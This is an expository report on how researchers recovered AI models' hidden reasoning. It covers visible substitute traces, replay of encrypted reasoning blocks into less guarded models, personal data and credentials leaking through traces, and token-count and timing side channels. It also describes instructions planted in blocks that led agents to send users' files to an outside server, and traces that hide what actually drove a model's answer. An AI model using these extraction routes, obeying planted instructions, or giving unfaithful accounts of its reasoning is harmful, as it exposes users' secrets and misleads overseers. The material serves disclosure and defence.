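A customer may not need to recover the hidden trace if the model will reason in visible text. Luo and colleagues turned hidden reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting for models that did not allow this, and gave the model a tool whose only purpose was to receive its reasoning. The resulting text can substitute for the hidden trace but is not a copy of it, because the model wrote it as visible output from the start.

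The visible substitute worked almost as well as hidden reasoning. On 80 competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25.0% with no reasoning, 97.5% with its normal hidden reasoning and 91.3% with the visible substitute. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 72.5%, 86.3% and 85.0% in the same three conditions. GPT-6 Astra, which cannot turn its hidden reasoning off entirely, solved 97.5% normally and 93.8% with the substitute, and in most of the substitute runs the API reported no hidden reasoning tokens. An explanation written after the model had found its answer could not have raised Sol's score from 25.0% to 91.3%, so Sol must have used the text to solve the problems. Asking Sol to show its steps in an ordinary answer raised its score only to 36.3%.

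Luo and colleagues could compare substitute traces with real ones on two open models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ROUGE-L overlap between a substitute trace and a real one was 0.188, compared with 0.198 between two real traces. The match was a little weaker for GLM-5.2. For the commercial models, the researchers say they cannot establish that the text is the genuine chain of thought.

With that reservation, the traces suggest that frontier models reason in different styles. On the mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra produced about 1,750 tokens on average, Sol 3,900, Opus 4.8 16,300 and Claude Sonnet 5 27,900. The billed token counts for normal hidden reasoning put the models in the same order, so the method is unlikely to have caused the differences. All four used a similar mix of analysis, calculation and checking, but Astra took fewer detours and skipped routine steps. In one chemistry problem,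 it added 48, 18 and 36 without first noting how many electrons each element contributes, which Sol and Opus both spelled out.

This brevity makes a trace harder for weaker models to use. Luo and colleagues gave other models Astra's traces, without the final answers, to help them solve the problems. Stronger models solved nearly as many as Astra had. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 of the 80 wrong, and in 15 of those the trace already stated the correct answer. If the same holds in training, the most capable teacher may not be the best one for a small student model. But Luo and colleagues did not train any student models, and a developer could probably have another model fill in the missing steps.

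The method failed in every test on the newer Claude models Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 refused to put its reasoning in the tool, though it would show its working when asked directly. For both Fable models, the API rejected the settings that the method needs. GPT-6 Astra had no such barrier when the researchers finished their experiments in early September 2026. They reported their observations to OpenAI and Anthropic.

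### Whether the trace explains the answer

A recovered trace has fidelity if it matches what the model wrote, but even a perfect copy may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. Researchers can test for faithfulness by altering steps in the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

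Traces often do badly on such tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took their answer from a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found this pattern across nine open-weight models, and warns that a trace can improve accuracy without showing when the model formed its answer. Traces tend to be more faithful when a model cannot solve the problem without them, so they may be more trustworthy on hard problems.

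This is a good objection to treating an extracted trace as an explanation, but it matters much less when the trace is used as training data. A student model can learn from a trace that misrepresents its own origins or even gets the problem wrong. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that students trained on traces that ended in wrong answers remained competitive with students trained on correct ones. The researchers suggest that both groups learn a shared pattern of reasoning.

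Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested how flawed reasoning traces can be and still be useful for training. They trained very small models on artificial school mathematics problems, in which a program can check every step. Lightly scrambling the words of the training traces had almost no effect on accuracy, even on problems harder than any in training, though none of the traces these models produced passed the check. Replacing the training traces with ones from unrelated problems reduced accuracy far more. Those models still answered 82% of problems of familiar difficulty correctly, but most of their successes were on short problems that may not have needed a trace. They got about 20% of 15-step problems right, and on harder problems they did little better than a model that always answers zero. Training traces apparently need to be relevant to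 the problem, even if their reasoning is invalid.

Faithfulness matters just as little to someone looking for a dangerous detail, since the detail works whether or not the model relied on it. But an unfaithful trace could mislead the airline passenger who wants to know why the assistant refused a refund, because it might cite the fare rules when something else decided the matter. The passenger would learn more by submitting the same claim again with one fact changed.

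## Encrypted reasoning blocks and why they could be read

The encrypted reasoning block that the airline's program receives contains a complete copy of the model's hidden reasoning, but the program can't read it. In the summer of 2026, researchers showed that someone holding a block from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could usually get its contents in plain text. The providers' own servers decrypted the blocks in conversations where they did not belong, so the researchers got the text without breaking the encryption.

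### Why the developer's program carries the reasoning

Many model APIs are stateless, so the server keeps no memory of a conversation between requests. The developer's program stores the transcript and sends the whole thing with each new message. The provider then doesn't have to store conversations, and any of its servers can handle any request. But the program can send back only what it has received, and the provider wants to keep the reasoning hidden from it.

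The model needs its old reasoning mainly when it uses tools. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) says the company trained its models to work without it in ordinary conversation. But when the airline's program sends back the result of a booking search, a stateless server treats this as a new request. Unless the earlier reasoning is sent too, the model has the booking record but not the reasoning that led to the search. OpenAI found that returning the reasoning improved results on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by about 3%, a modest gain measured on models that are now old.

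Providers have since come to rely more on the blocks. Anthropic requires programs to return them during tool use, and its recent models also keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while many older ones kept only the current turn's reasoning. In *Thought signatures*, named after its term for the blocks, Google tells developers using Gemini 3 models to return them even at the lowest reasoning setting. A long session can therefore accumulate a lot of hidden text. The 6,708 published agent sessions that Panfilov and colleagues later collected contained 315,320 blocks, or about 47 each.

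A provider could instead store the reasoning and give the program a reference number. OpenAI offers this option too, but some customers can't use it because their rules or contracts forbid the provider from storing their data. These customers use zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines as a promise not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. When their program returns an encrypted block, the server decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it. The server encrypts any new reasoning before sending it out.

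The customer does not want the provider to keep the hidden reasoning, so the provider sends it back in an encrypted block that the customer is not meant to read. A full copy therefore sits on a computer the provider does not control for as long as the customer keeps it.

### What authenticated encryption leaves open

As of July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had published a detailed description of how it encrypted these blocks. Outsiders had to work it out from how the blocks behaved. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green noted that the unreadable part grew when the model thought for longer, and that changing any of it produced an error when the block went back to the server. Both observations fit authenticated encryption, a standard technique that combines secrecy with a check against tampering. (Anthropic calls the field that holds the block a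 "signature", but Green found no sign of a digital signature in it.)

To make a block, the server scrambles the reasoning with a secret key, which produces the ciphertext. It then calculates a short value called a tag:

tag = F(key, nonce, context, ciphertext)

The nonce is a number the server uses for only one message, and F is a function that nobody can compute without the key. The context, which cryptographers call associated data, is any further information the server chooses to include. When the block comes back, the server recalculates the tag and rejects the block if the result differs from the tag it contains.

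Without the key, the airline's program can't read the reasoning. It also can't produce a valid tag, so the model won't accept reasoning that the program has altered or written itself.

Neither guarantee covers where the block is sent. A valid tag proves that the provider made the block, but an exact copy has the same valid tag wherever someone sends it. Likewise, a concert ticket with a good hologram but no date is very hard to forge, but it admits the holder on any night. Sending an unaltered block into a conversation, account or model other than the one it came from is called a replay.

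The nonce does not prevent replay, because it is sent inside the block. Many systems prevent replay by recording the messages they receive and rejecting duplicates, but a stateless server keeps no such record. Rejecting duplicates would also block legitimate programs, which repeatedly resend the same blocks as a conversation grows.

If the server includes the account and the conversation as context in the calculation, a block moved to another account or conversation will fail the check even if it is unaltered. If the context is empty or the same for everyone, the block is valid wherever the server holds the key.

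### Green's replays and the first replies

Green came across the blocks in May 2026, when an error message mentioned a signature on a model's reasoning, and spent a weekend investigating. Any change to a block caused an error, so Green resent the blocks unchanged. OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers accepted them out of order, in new sessions and in sessions under a different account. OpenAI's also accepted blocks from one model in a conversation with another, while the Claude models did so less consistently.

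A server might accept and decrypt a block but leave it out of what the model reads. Most of Green's replays had no visible effect. But in one test, Green had a model reason about a social security number, then replayed the block into a fresh session on another account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number there without any prompting, so at least some of the time the model was reading reasoning from another conversation.

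Green could not reliably extract secrets this way. If the original conversation included an instruction to keep the number from the user, the model mostly followed it, even after the block had moved to a new session. Green published the work partly so that someone else could try to find a reliable method.

Green inferred from the replays across accounts that each provider was probably encrypting every customer's reasoning with one global key. That is the simplest explanation, since a server that tried only the requesting account's own key would have failed to open another account's block. But the replays could also have worked with separate keys, if each block carried a label identifying its key and the server used that key without checking that the block belonged to the requesting account. Panfilov and colleagues also concluded from their experiments that providers appeared to use a single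 key, but neither they nor Green could see inside the servers.

Which of these is true makes no difference to someone replaying a block, but Green pointed out that it matters more to customers with zero data retention. These customers store the ciphertext in their own logs, while the provider keeps the key. If one rarely changed key protects everybody, a thief who obtained it could read any customer's stored blocks. Separate keys would limit the damage to one account.

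OpenAI was already checking which organization some blocks came from. LiteLLM makes software that spreads a company's requests over several accounts, and in February 2026 its users' follow-up requests began to fail. In *Incident Report*, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) traced the failures to blocks sent to an account in a different organization from the one that produced them. The error message was that the organization did not match. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex App*, a user reported the same message after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key.

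These reports are hard to reconcile with Green's success three months later. The check may have applied only to some products or account types. It did not cover everything, because in July Panfilov and colleagues could still decode OpenAI blocks that strangers had published. Kankute and colleagues took the error to mean that each organization had its own key, but a server that compared an account label inside the block would return the same message.

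Green reported the replays to both companies through their bug bounty programs, along with a way to infer secrets from how long a model reasons. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the report. Green sent the test scripts, but too late to change the outcome. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in either finding, though it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was fine, but argued that companies that encrypt reasoning should do it properly, and urged both to stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts.

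Anthropic's reply was defensible given the evidence it had. Green had moved text from one conversation to another but had not got a model to reveal anything it would normally refuse to reveal. But Anthropic judged the flaw by what one person had managed in a weekend. Fixing it would have required changing what the server checks, which would also have prevented exploits nobody had yet thought of.

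### A less guarded model reads the block

Panfilov and colleagues, mainly from German research institutes and security companies, built directly on Green's post. By early July, about five weeks after the post appeared, they were recovering hidden reasoning from all three providers.

They distinguished three kinds of replay by what each allows. Moving a block to another session lets a user place it in a conversation they wrote. Moving it to another account lets them do the same with someone else's block. Moving it to another model lets them choose which model reads it, an option Green had not managed to exploit.

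Cheaper, faster models often get less of the training and filtering that keeps a provider's best models from revealing their reasoning. In July 2026, a less guarded model would accept an encrypted reasoning block from a well-guarded model of the same provider and treat the contents as its own earlier thinking. The researchers could then get it to reveal them.

The well-guarded model did not refuse, because the request was an ordinary programming problem, which it answered. A provider monitoring requests to its best model for signs of extraction would have seen nothing suspicious. If the block came from a published log, the person decoding it would not have needed to contact that model at all.

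Which models could read a block depended on the provider. Every Gemini model in the study could read every other Gemini model's blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read one another's blocks and those of the earlier OpenAI models in the study, but the earlier models could not read theirs. The Claude models could generally read one another's blocks, except that only Claude Fable 5 could read its own. Anthropic was evidently able to confine a model's reasoning to that model before anyone published the attack, since it had done so for Claude Fable 5.

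With Anthropic, one fixed request was enough to decode every trace in the main comparison. OpenAI had additional safeguards against copying, so the researchers had to adapt their requests and try repeatedly, but they still succeeded. They estimated that decoding 10,000 traces at Anthropic's ordinary prices would have cost about $720, on top of the cost of generating them.

### How closely the recovered text matched

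The researchers tested each model on 120 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. To measure the fidelity of each recovered text, they divided its length in tokens by the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed for the original. A complete copy gives a ratio of 1, while one missing a tenth of the text gives about 0.9.

Across the 17 models, Panfilov and colleagues found that the median ratio of recovered to original length was 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length, which for a trace of 8,000 tokens means 7,600 to 8,400 tokens. The co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner reports these results in the group's account for the security company Snyk.

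These figures rule out the most common failure in earlier extraction work, in which the model condenses its reasoning as it writes it out, because a condensed copy would be consistently too short. They also make it very unlikely that a weaker model made up the traces entirely. The traces ranged from a few tokens to many thousands, so the weaker model would have had to match the length of another model's hidden reasoning on problem after problem.

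The match may look slightly closer than it is in places. The experiment capped generation at 12,000 tokens, and traces that reached the cap cluster there. Agreement at the cap means less because a faulty copy that ran on too long could have stopped at the same limit. For OpenAI's models, the researchers sampled several attempts and kept the best, which would have improved the ratios if they chose by length. Neither point could plausibly explain a result this strong across three companies.

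Length can't show whether individual words are right, but other evidence helps. In one small but clear case, Green had supplied a social security number and could see that the same digits came back. Some blocks that Panfilov and colleagues decoded from public logs held private details that were not in the visible conversation, so the decoding model could not have copied them from there. The recovered GPT-5 reasoning was also clipped and barely grammatical, with oddities like those that earlier research had reported in OpenAI's models.

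Beurer-Kellner concludes that the recovered text "can be treated as the original", but the paper's claim is more cautious. Small errors in the text would matter little to someone training a student model, but a single wrong character would make a recovered password useless.

### Tying a block to where it came from

The researchers reported the attack to the providers, along with Microsoft and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, before publishing in August 2026. This time every provider acknowledged the report, and by the time the paper appeared, the attack it described no longer worked against any of them. The underlying flaw was the one Green had described in May, but the researchers had now shown how it could be used.

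The remedy is to bind each block to its conversation, account or model, so that the server rejects or ignores it elsewhere. When the server makes a block, it can include the account, the model name and a hash of the conversation so far in the tag calculation. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if any part of the text changes. When a block comes back, the server recalculates these values from the request. If the block has moved, the values differ and the tag fails verification.

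Binding doesn't require the provider to store anything. A program using the API as intended sends the whole conversation with every request, and the server can recalculate the hash from that. Binding therefore suits customers with zero data retention, who could not accept the simpler remedy of keeping all reasoning on the provider's servers.

What binding stops depends on what goes into the context:

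| The server ties the block to | This stops | This remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The account | A stranger decoding a block from someone else's log | A customer decoding blocks from their own account |
| The model | A less guarded model reading a better guarded model's reasoning | Replay into a new conversation with the same model |
| The conversation so far | Moving the block into a different or invented history | Asking for the reasoning in the original conversation |

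A rival developer collecting training data mostly generates its own blocks, so tying each block to the account that generated it would barely slow the developer down. For an airline worried about a leaked log, the account check is the most important of the three. A provider that wants to prevent both the data collection and the reading of leaked logs has to check more than the account.

Tighter checks also cause problems for honest customers. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers originally made blocks portable so that a conversation could switch to another model without losing its reasoning. Programs also shorten old messages to save money, and a strict check on the conversation can't distinguish this from tampering. Anthropic has compromised on switching models. On its own API, the better protected Claude Fable 5.2 can read blocks from several other Claude models, but the only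 other model that can read Fable 5.2's blocks is its sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

Outsiders know more about what each provider could have changed than about what it did change. The Snyk account describes the repair in general terms, as adding session information so that a block passes the check only in its original conversation and with its original model. That fits Anthropic's newer models, for which Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes checks on the conversation, the model and in some cases the account, but it fits OpenAI less well. Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, reports for the security company Xint that OpenAI's August repair blocked only replay into a different model. The report adds that reasoning could still leak through context compaction, in which a model condenses a long conversation, until OpenAI fixed this related weakness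 on October 23, 2026.

A provider can also bind every block to its account while still encrypting them all with one key. Users could then no longer replay blocks from other accounts, but a stolen key would expose as much as before. Green's advice to improve key management therefore still applies to a provider that has fixed only the account check.

### Some model still has to read it

Even a perfectly bound block works in one place, and a model reads it there. The airline's model can't continue with the refund unless the server decrypts its earlier reasoning and returns it to the model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe encrypted reasoning as "semi-hidden" at best. However good the encryption is, anyone who can get that model to repeat the text can read it.

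Qu and colleagues had done this by having models copy their reasoning into a tool call in the same conversation. Checking each block's origin would not have stopped them, because every block was still in the conversation that produced it. Storing the reasoning on the provider's servers would not have stopped them either. The program would have no block to replay, but the model would still read the reasoning and could copy it into a tool call.

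Binding does make the reasoning harder to extract, because an attacker has to use the model that wrote it, which may have much better defenses, rather than whichever compatible model is most compliant. Published results give a rough idea of how much harder. When Qu and colleagues asked commercial models for their own reasoning, at most 36.5% of the texts recovered from any one model came within 10% of the billed length. In a separate study that used replay, more than 80% came within 5%. The studies used different questions and mostly different models, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large.

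A provider could go further and delete the reasoning as soon as the model finishes a turn, an alternative that Panfilov and colleagues raise. This would leave no block to protect afterwards and none in the customer's logs. But the reasoning would still have to be kept while the model waited for a tool, and an agent may make dozens of tool calls in a single turn. Providers seem to be moving in the opposite direction, since newer models keep more of their earlier reasoning.

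A repair on the server also can't recall blocks that customers have already published or shared. It can stop people from decoding them in future if the new checks also cover old blocks. But it can't undo any decoding that took place before August, and the people who posted the logs can't find out whether it happened. Panfilov and colleagues advise them to treat whatever the model reasoned about as already disclosed, and to remove the blocks entirely before sharing a log again, because only the provider can check what they contain.

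## Private data and withheld content inside reasoning

One of the public logs that Panfilov and colleagues decoded came from a developer who had pasted an API key, a code that gives a program access to a paid service, into a chat with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's hidden reasoning contained a copy of the key, a statement that its exposure was a security issue, and a conclusion that the reply should not repeat it. Even if the reply left out the key, the published log still contained a second copy in the hidden reasoning.

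This happens because a reasoning model works through its decisions in writing, so it may write down a private or hazardous detail while deciding to leave it out of the answer. An answer that omits such details is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning omitted them too.

### How often reasoning repeats personal data

In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Tommaso Green and colleagues measured this for personal assistants. They invented eight errands, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and 20 users, each with 26 facts such as a name, an age and health conditions. For each of the 4,160 combinations of user, fact and errand, they asked a model whether it should share the fact. A doctor's office has good reason to ask for the user's age, for example, but a restaurant doesn't. They told the model to use placeholders instead of real values in its reasoning, then used a second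 model to search both the reasoning and the answer for private data.

The reasoning models mostly did not follow the instruction. Across eight of them, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real value, with six models close to half. Seven used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 5%. The researchers chose only open models because they could read the traces.

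The cause seems fairly mechanical. The researchers read 100 leaking traces and found that about three quarters stated the private fact outright, as in "The user's age is 34." Another 17% listed several facts, and 7% referred to the user by name.

Forcing three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175 raised the share of answers that kept private facts private by about 10 percentage points, but it also raised the share of reasoning traces containing private data by about 12 points. Someone who tested only the answers would have concluded that longer reasoning protects privacy.

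Some of this text leaked without an attacker. In 5.6% of replies on average, the model kept reasoning in the visible answer, sometimes after it had refused to share the fact. The researchers also replaced every private value in the trace with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. On average, the models then shared 8 percentage points fewer of the facts they should have shared, while their privacy score improved by only 3 points. Two models' privacy scores did not change because those models took the private values from the original prompt.

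Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, found a similar effect. When they asked six models to reason step by step in visible text, average leakage of personal data rose from 52% to 86%. However, their prompts asked for the data directly, and the step-by-step version also required a fixed format, so some of the rise may come from the changed request.

Newer models still expose private data in their reasoning, though some do so much less. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) placed three invented people's records in a system prompt and told each model to disclose a record only to the person it concerned. In four families of open models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies had protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B rarely leaked records in its answers, but half of its replies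 exposed one in either the reasoning or the answer, compared with 3% for Gemma 4 31B. Also telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

In one of these tests, hidden reasoning leaked private information even though users never saw the reasoning. Users asked Qwen3 32B whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. It refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. For most people without a diagnosis, it answered "no". The model had looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal was evidence that the person had one.

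Other researchers are more hopeful about instructions. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, report that prompts alone substantially reduced personal data in the reasoning of the most capable models they tested, while weaker models needed further training. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) treats the leaks as a failure to follow instructions inside the trace, and trains models to follow instructions there about things like format and style, without mentioning privacy. Such training may well work, but it directly shapes the trace, which OpenAI said it wanted to avoid so that it could monitor what its models were thinking. A rule against copying card numbers probably harms monitoring less than a rule against alarming thoughts, but a provider would have to check.

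### What the public logs contained

The people in those experiments were invented. Panfilov and colleagues looked for real people in 6,708 agent sessions that developers had published on GitHub and Hugging Face. They decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks by replaying them to less guarded models. Claude Haiku 4.5 then flagged 76,778 items that looked sensitive, though many were placeholders or setting names with no value attached. A second classifier kept 2,194 as genuine, and removing duplicates left 941.

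The paper's headline figures are 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, but Panfilov and colleagues also published a web article that gives 704 items from genuine user sessions. The two counts cover different things. The headline figures include benchmark runs, in which researchers test agents on set tasks, and some benchmarks supply a complete fictional customer with a passport and a payment card. The 704 excludes those runs but adds file paths, web addresses and other technical details. Adding up the paper's categories shows how the numbers fit together:

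| Distinct items recovered | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, found only in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

Of the 704 items, 279 are file and repository paths. The 330 that matter most for privacy are 204 pieces of personal data and 126 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

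These counts are approximate. The second classifier judged whether a value had the form of a real secret, counted keys that users said they had revoked, and treated doubtful cases as real. Some of the 126 credentials may therefore have been useless by the time anyone decoded them. The counts may also miss real data, because the second classifier judged only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks that the first had flagged, and the benchmark runs left out of the 704 may contain real details of the people who ran them.

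Only 0.3% of the blocks contained sensitive items, but 4.9% of the sessions did, because a session has dozens of blocks. The researchers expect private logs to contain them more often, since people are less likely to publish a session in which they handled something sensitive.

A small study of one developer's records supports that expectation. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident way to record what coding agents do, examined 45 of the developer's sessions and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. The strings appeared in 1,326 records. Only 44 of these were messages typed by a human, and the rest were the agents' messages and the commands they sent to tools. The records were readable, so the figures don't measure leaks in hidden reasoning, but they show how freely an agent repeats a secret once it has one.

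### Why the people who shared the logs could not redact them

Developers who clean a log before publishing it typically search for the password and delete every match. This search misses any password inside an encrypted block, which they can't read or edit. They can only delete the whole block or publish it intact, and until the summer of 2026 they had little reason to think the choice mattered.

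Panfilov and colleagues found that asking an agent to remove private data was a recurring cause of leaks, because the model rereads the conversation and lists in its reasoning the values it has to remove. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote out the API keys that had to be removed before the developer's code could become public.

Sixty-four items appeared only in reasoning. Users may have removed them from the visible text before sharing the logs, or the model may have drawn them from memory, meaning information that an agent keeps from earlier sessions. In the second case, the person sharing the log might never have typed the item in that session.

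The other 640 items, 91% of the total, were also in the visible text, where anyone could read them without decoding a block. This suggests that the encryption flaw added fairly little to what careless publishers had already exposed. The researchers reply that the flaw also exposed careful publishers, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly. That is a good reply, although the scan can't show how many of these users had tried to clean their logs.

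### Hazardous material behind safe answers

Providers train models to keep hazardous details out of their answers, but they have reason not to apply the same training to the reasoning trace if they want to monitor it. The trace can therefore still contain hazardous material that the model or a filter has removed from the answer.

Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 that contained harmful information, although the visible answer was benign. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the model's reasoning contains such material.

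Studies of open models come closer to measuring how often reasoning contains such content. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, collected 5,000 replies from four models to a mix of safe and unsafe prompts. Three other models, deciding by majority vote, classed 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the answers as unsafe.

Although those figures are nearly equal, unsafe reasoning could have come with a safe answer in anywhere from 1% to 46% of replies, depending on how often the unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers occurred in the same reply. Two of the four models were also versions deliberately modified not to refuse, so their answers were unsafe far more often than a commercial product's would be.

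Earlier work suggests that a model's reasoning can be less safe than its final answer. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a safety assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and related models, found that their reasoning may contain risks that do not appear in the answer. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites a 2025 finding that the reasoning is safe less often than the answer, and that unsafe reasoning is the main cause of unsafe answers. These results should not be applied directly to Claude or GPT models, which have had different safety training.

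A provider can also run its safety filter on the reasoning, but filters are less reliable there. Wu and colleagues tested 18 filters, and 14 did best on prompts, next best on answers and worst on reasoning. They scored each filter out of 100, penalizing both missed hazards and false alarms. The best filter for reasoning scored 84 there and 86 on answers, but WildGuard, an older filter, scored 60 on reasoning and 70 on answers.

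### How much the fragments would help

Panfilov and colleagues say the material they recovered could aid misuse, but they did not measure by how much. The label "unsafe" doesn't show this either, because in *TRACE* it covers nine categories of risk, including hate speech and extremism, and much of the content in those categories gives nobody a new ability to do harm.

The fragment's importance depends on how much further a person could get with it than without it. The two models with their refusals removed are small and free to download. If models like these can already explain something, extracting the same explanation from a commercial model's trace takes a lot of effort and gains a person almost nothing.

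A single leaked paragraph of reasoning could make a real difference if it contains information that the strongest models have but public sources and open models lack, or if it corrects a mistake in someone's existing plan. But traces are unreliable because they include ideas the model tried and rejected, and someone who badly needs the help may struggle to tell which ideas those are. An expert could tell more easily but probably needs the help less. The extra help is therefore likely to be small for most requests, but it could be large for a few of the most dangerous ones. Their number may grow as the best models learn more that is not in the public literature.

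Panfilov and colleagues partly accept the strongest safety argument for hiding traces, which is that it lets a model consider harmful information without passing it on. They weigh this benefit against the privacy leaks, which users could neither see nor prevent.

### Instructions planted in a block

Encrypted reasoning blocks can also bring unwanted text into a conversation. Developers sometimes resume a session that someone else has published, including its reasoning blocks, to avoid paying for the same work twice. If someone has planted an instruction in one of those blocks, the model may treat it as its own earlier thinking and act on it. The developer can't read the block, and a monitor that checks only the visible conversation won't detect the instruction. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which followed planted instructions to send a user's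 files to an outside server. The researchers could no longer carry out the attack after the providers' fixes in the summer of 2026, but it is still unwise to give blocks from a stranger's log to an agent that can send files.

### What users can do

Deleting the reasoning blocks before sharing a log takes nothing away from human readers, but anyone who resumes the session will lack the model's earlier reasoning. The visible text needs cleaning as well, because most of the leaked items also appeared there. Software can do part of this cleaning automatically. The recording system proposed in *Soei* removes secrets before it saves anything, and its log of the same 45 sessions contained no strings that matched the credential patterns. Such a filter works only on text it can read, so it can't replace deleting the reasoning blocks.

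If a log is already public, deleting the blocks doesn't remove copies that other people have made. The owner should replace every password and key the agent handled, so that the old ones no longer work. *Soei* gives the same advice about the credentials found in its own records. Personal data is harder to deal with, because the airline's passenger can't change their date of birth or medical history.

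Providers can bind each block to the account that created it, which protects people who never learn that their log has leaked. Anthropic now does this for four of its recent models. For blocks published before such checks existed, Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old encryption keys and refuse to decode anything made with them. This would make the published blocks permanently unreadable, but customers could no longer resume their old sessions with the reasoning intact. The researchers suggest a transition period in which customers could prove that a session was theirs and have its blocks reissued.

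## Token counts and response times that reveal a secret

New keys and stricter checks can make a published reasoning block permanently unreadable, but anyone who has the block can still see its length. The bill also shows how many reasoning tokens the model used, and the user can time the response. These signals don't include any of the hidden reasoning's text, but they can reveal a secret if the model reasons longer for one value of the secret than for another.

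### Work that depends on a secret

This kind of leak is an old problem in cryptography. *Language-based Security and Time-inserting Supervisor* (2025) reviews attacks in which someone worked out a private key by carefully timing a device's calculations with it. One of these attacks succeeded against smart cards using RSA, a widely used encryption method.

*Violet* (2026), which presents a logic for proving that programs keep secrets, gives the example of a program that performs one slow operation for each 1 in a secret 64-digit binary number. Anyone who times the program learns how many 1s the number contains, though not where they are. The program would be safe if its running time did not depend on the secret, a property called constant time. A programmer could achieve this by making the program perform the slow operation 64 times whatever the number is.

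A language model has no such loop to rewrite, because nobody wrote out the steps it follows. Reasoning models are also meant to vary their effort. OpenAI tells developers that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones. If something in the system prompt makes a task easier or harder, it will also tend to change the length of the reasoning trace.

### Measuring a leak in bits

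The standard measure of a leak is how much it reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies it to chatbots:

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X)

S is the secret and X is whatever the observer measures. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the measurement, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. H(S | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information, I(S; X), is H(S) minus H(S | X).

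Suppose the secret is a coin toss, and a guess based on response time is correct in 75% of cases. The observer still has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the measurement leaked 0.19 bits. If the guess were correct in only half of cases, the measurement would have leaked nothing. In the *Violet* example, the number of 1s reveals about 4 bits of a randomly chosen 64-bit secret.

Small leaks add up because much of the error in a measurement is random. A busy server may delay one quick answer, but it is unlikely to delay all of them. If each guess is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of nine guesses is right about 95% of the time. Repeating the measurement does not remove an error that is the same every time.

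Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proved that the minimum number of queries an attacker needs rises with the length of the secret and is inversely proportional to the information leaked per query. They tested this rule on seven models with several attacks, including system prompt extraction. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen. The rule fitted only attacks that adapted each query to earlier replies. The experiments did not cover token counts or response times, but the proof applies to any signal that depends on the secret.

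### Where the length of hidden reasoning shows

Customers can see the length of hidden reasoning on their bills. Anthropic's *extended thinking* explains that the billed token count covers the full reasoning trace, so it doesn't match the length of the visible summary.

| Signal | Who can see it | How well it tracks the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens in the usage report | The operator's program | Exactly, according to OpenAI |
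| Size of the encrypted reasoning block | The operator's program, and anyone with a published log | It grows and shrinks with the trace |
| Wait for the answer | Anyone using the assistant | Roughly, because server load and the network also affect it |

The airline's program gets the best measurements, but the airline has little use for them because it wrote the system prompt. A passenger who wants to know the cap on compensation can only time the responses. Exact token counts are a greater risk when an operator passes usage figures on to its users, or when the secret belongs to the provider.

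*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a way for providers to prove that they ran a model as promised. The proposal has to list everything its proofs may reveal, and it includes the length of the hidden chain of thought, which it treats as public because the APIs already disclose it.

### Matthew Green's one-byte experiment

In the same weekend project that produced the block replays, Matthew Green tested whether the length of hidden reasoning could reveal a secret that the model refused to state (*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). He considered an application whose instructions contained a secret and a strict order never to tell it to the user. The test secret was one byte (eight bits).

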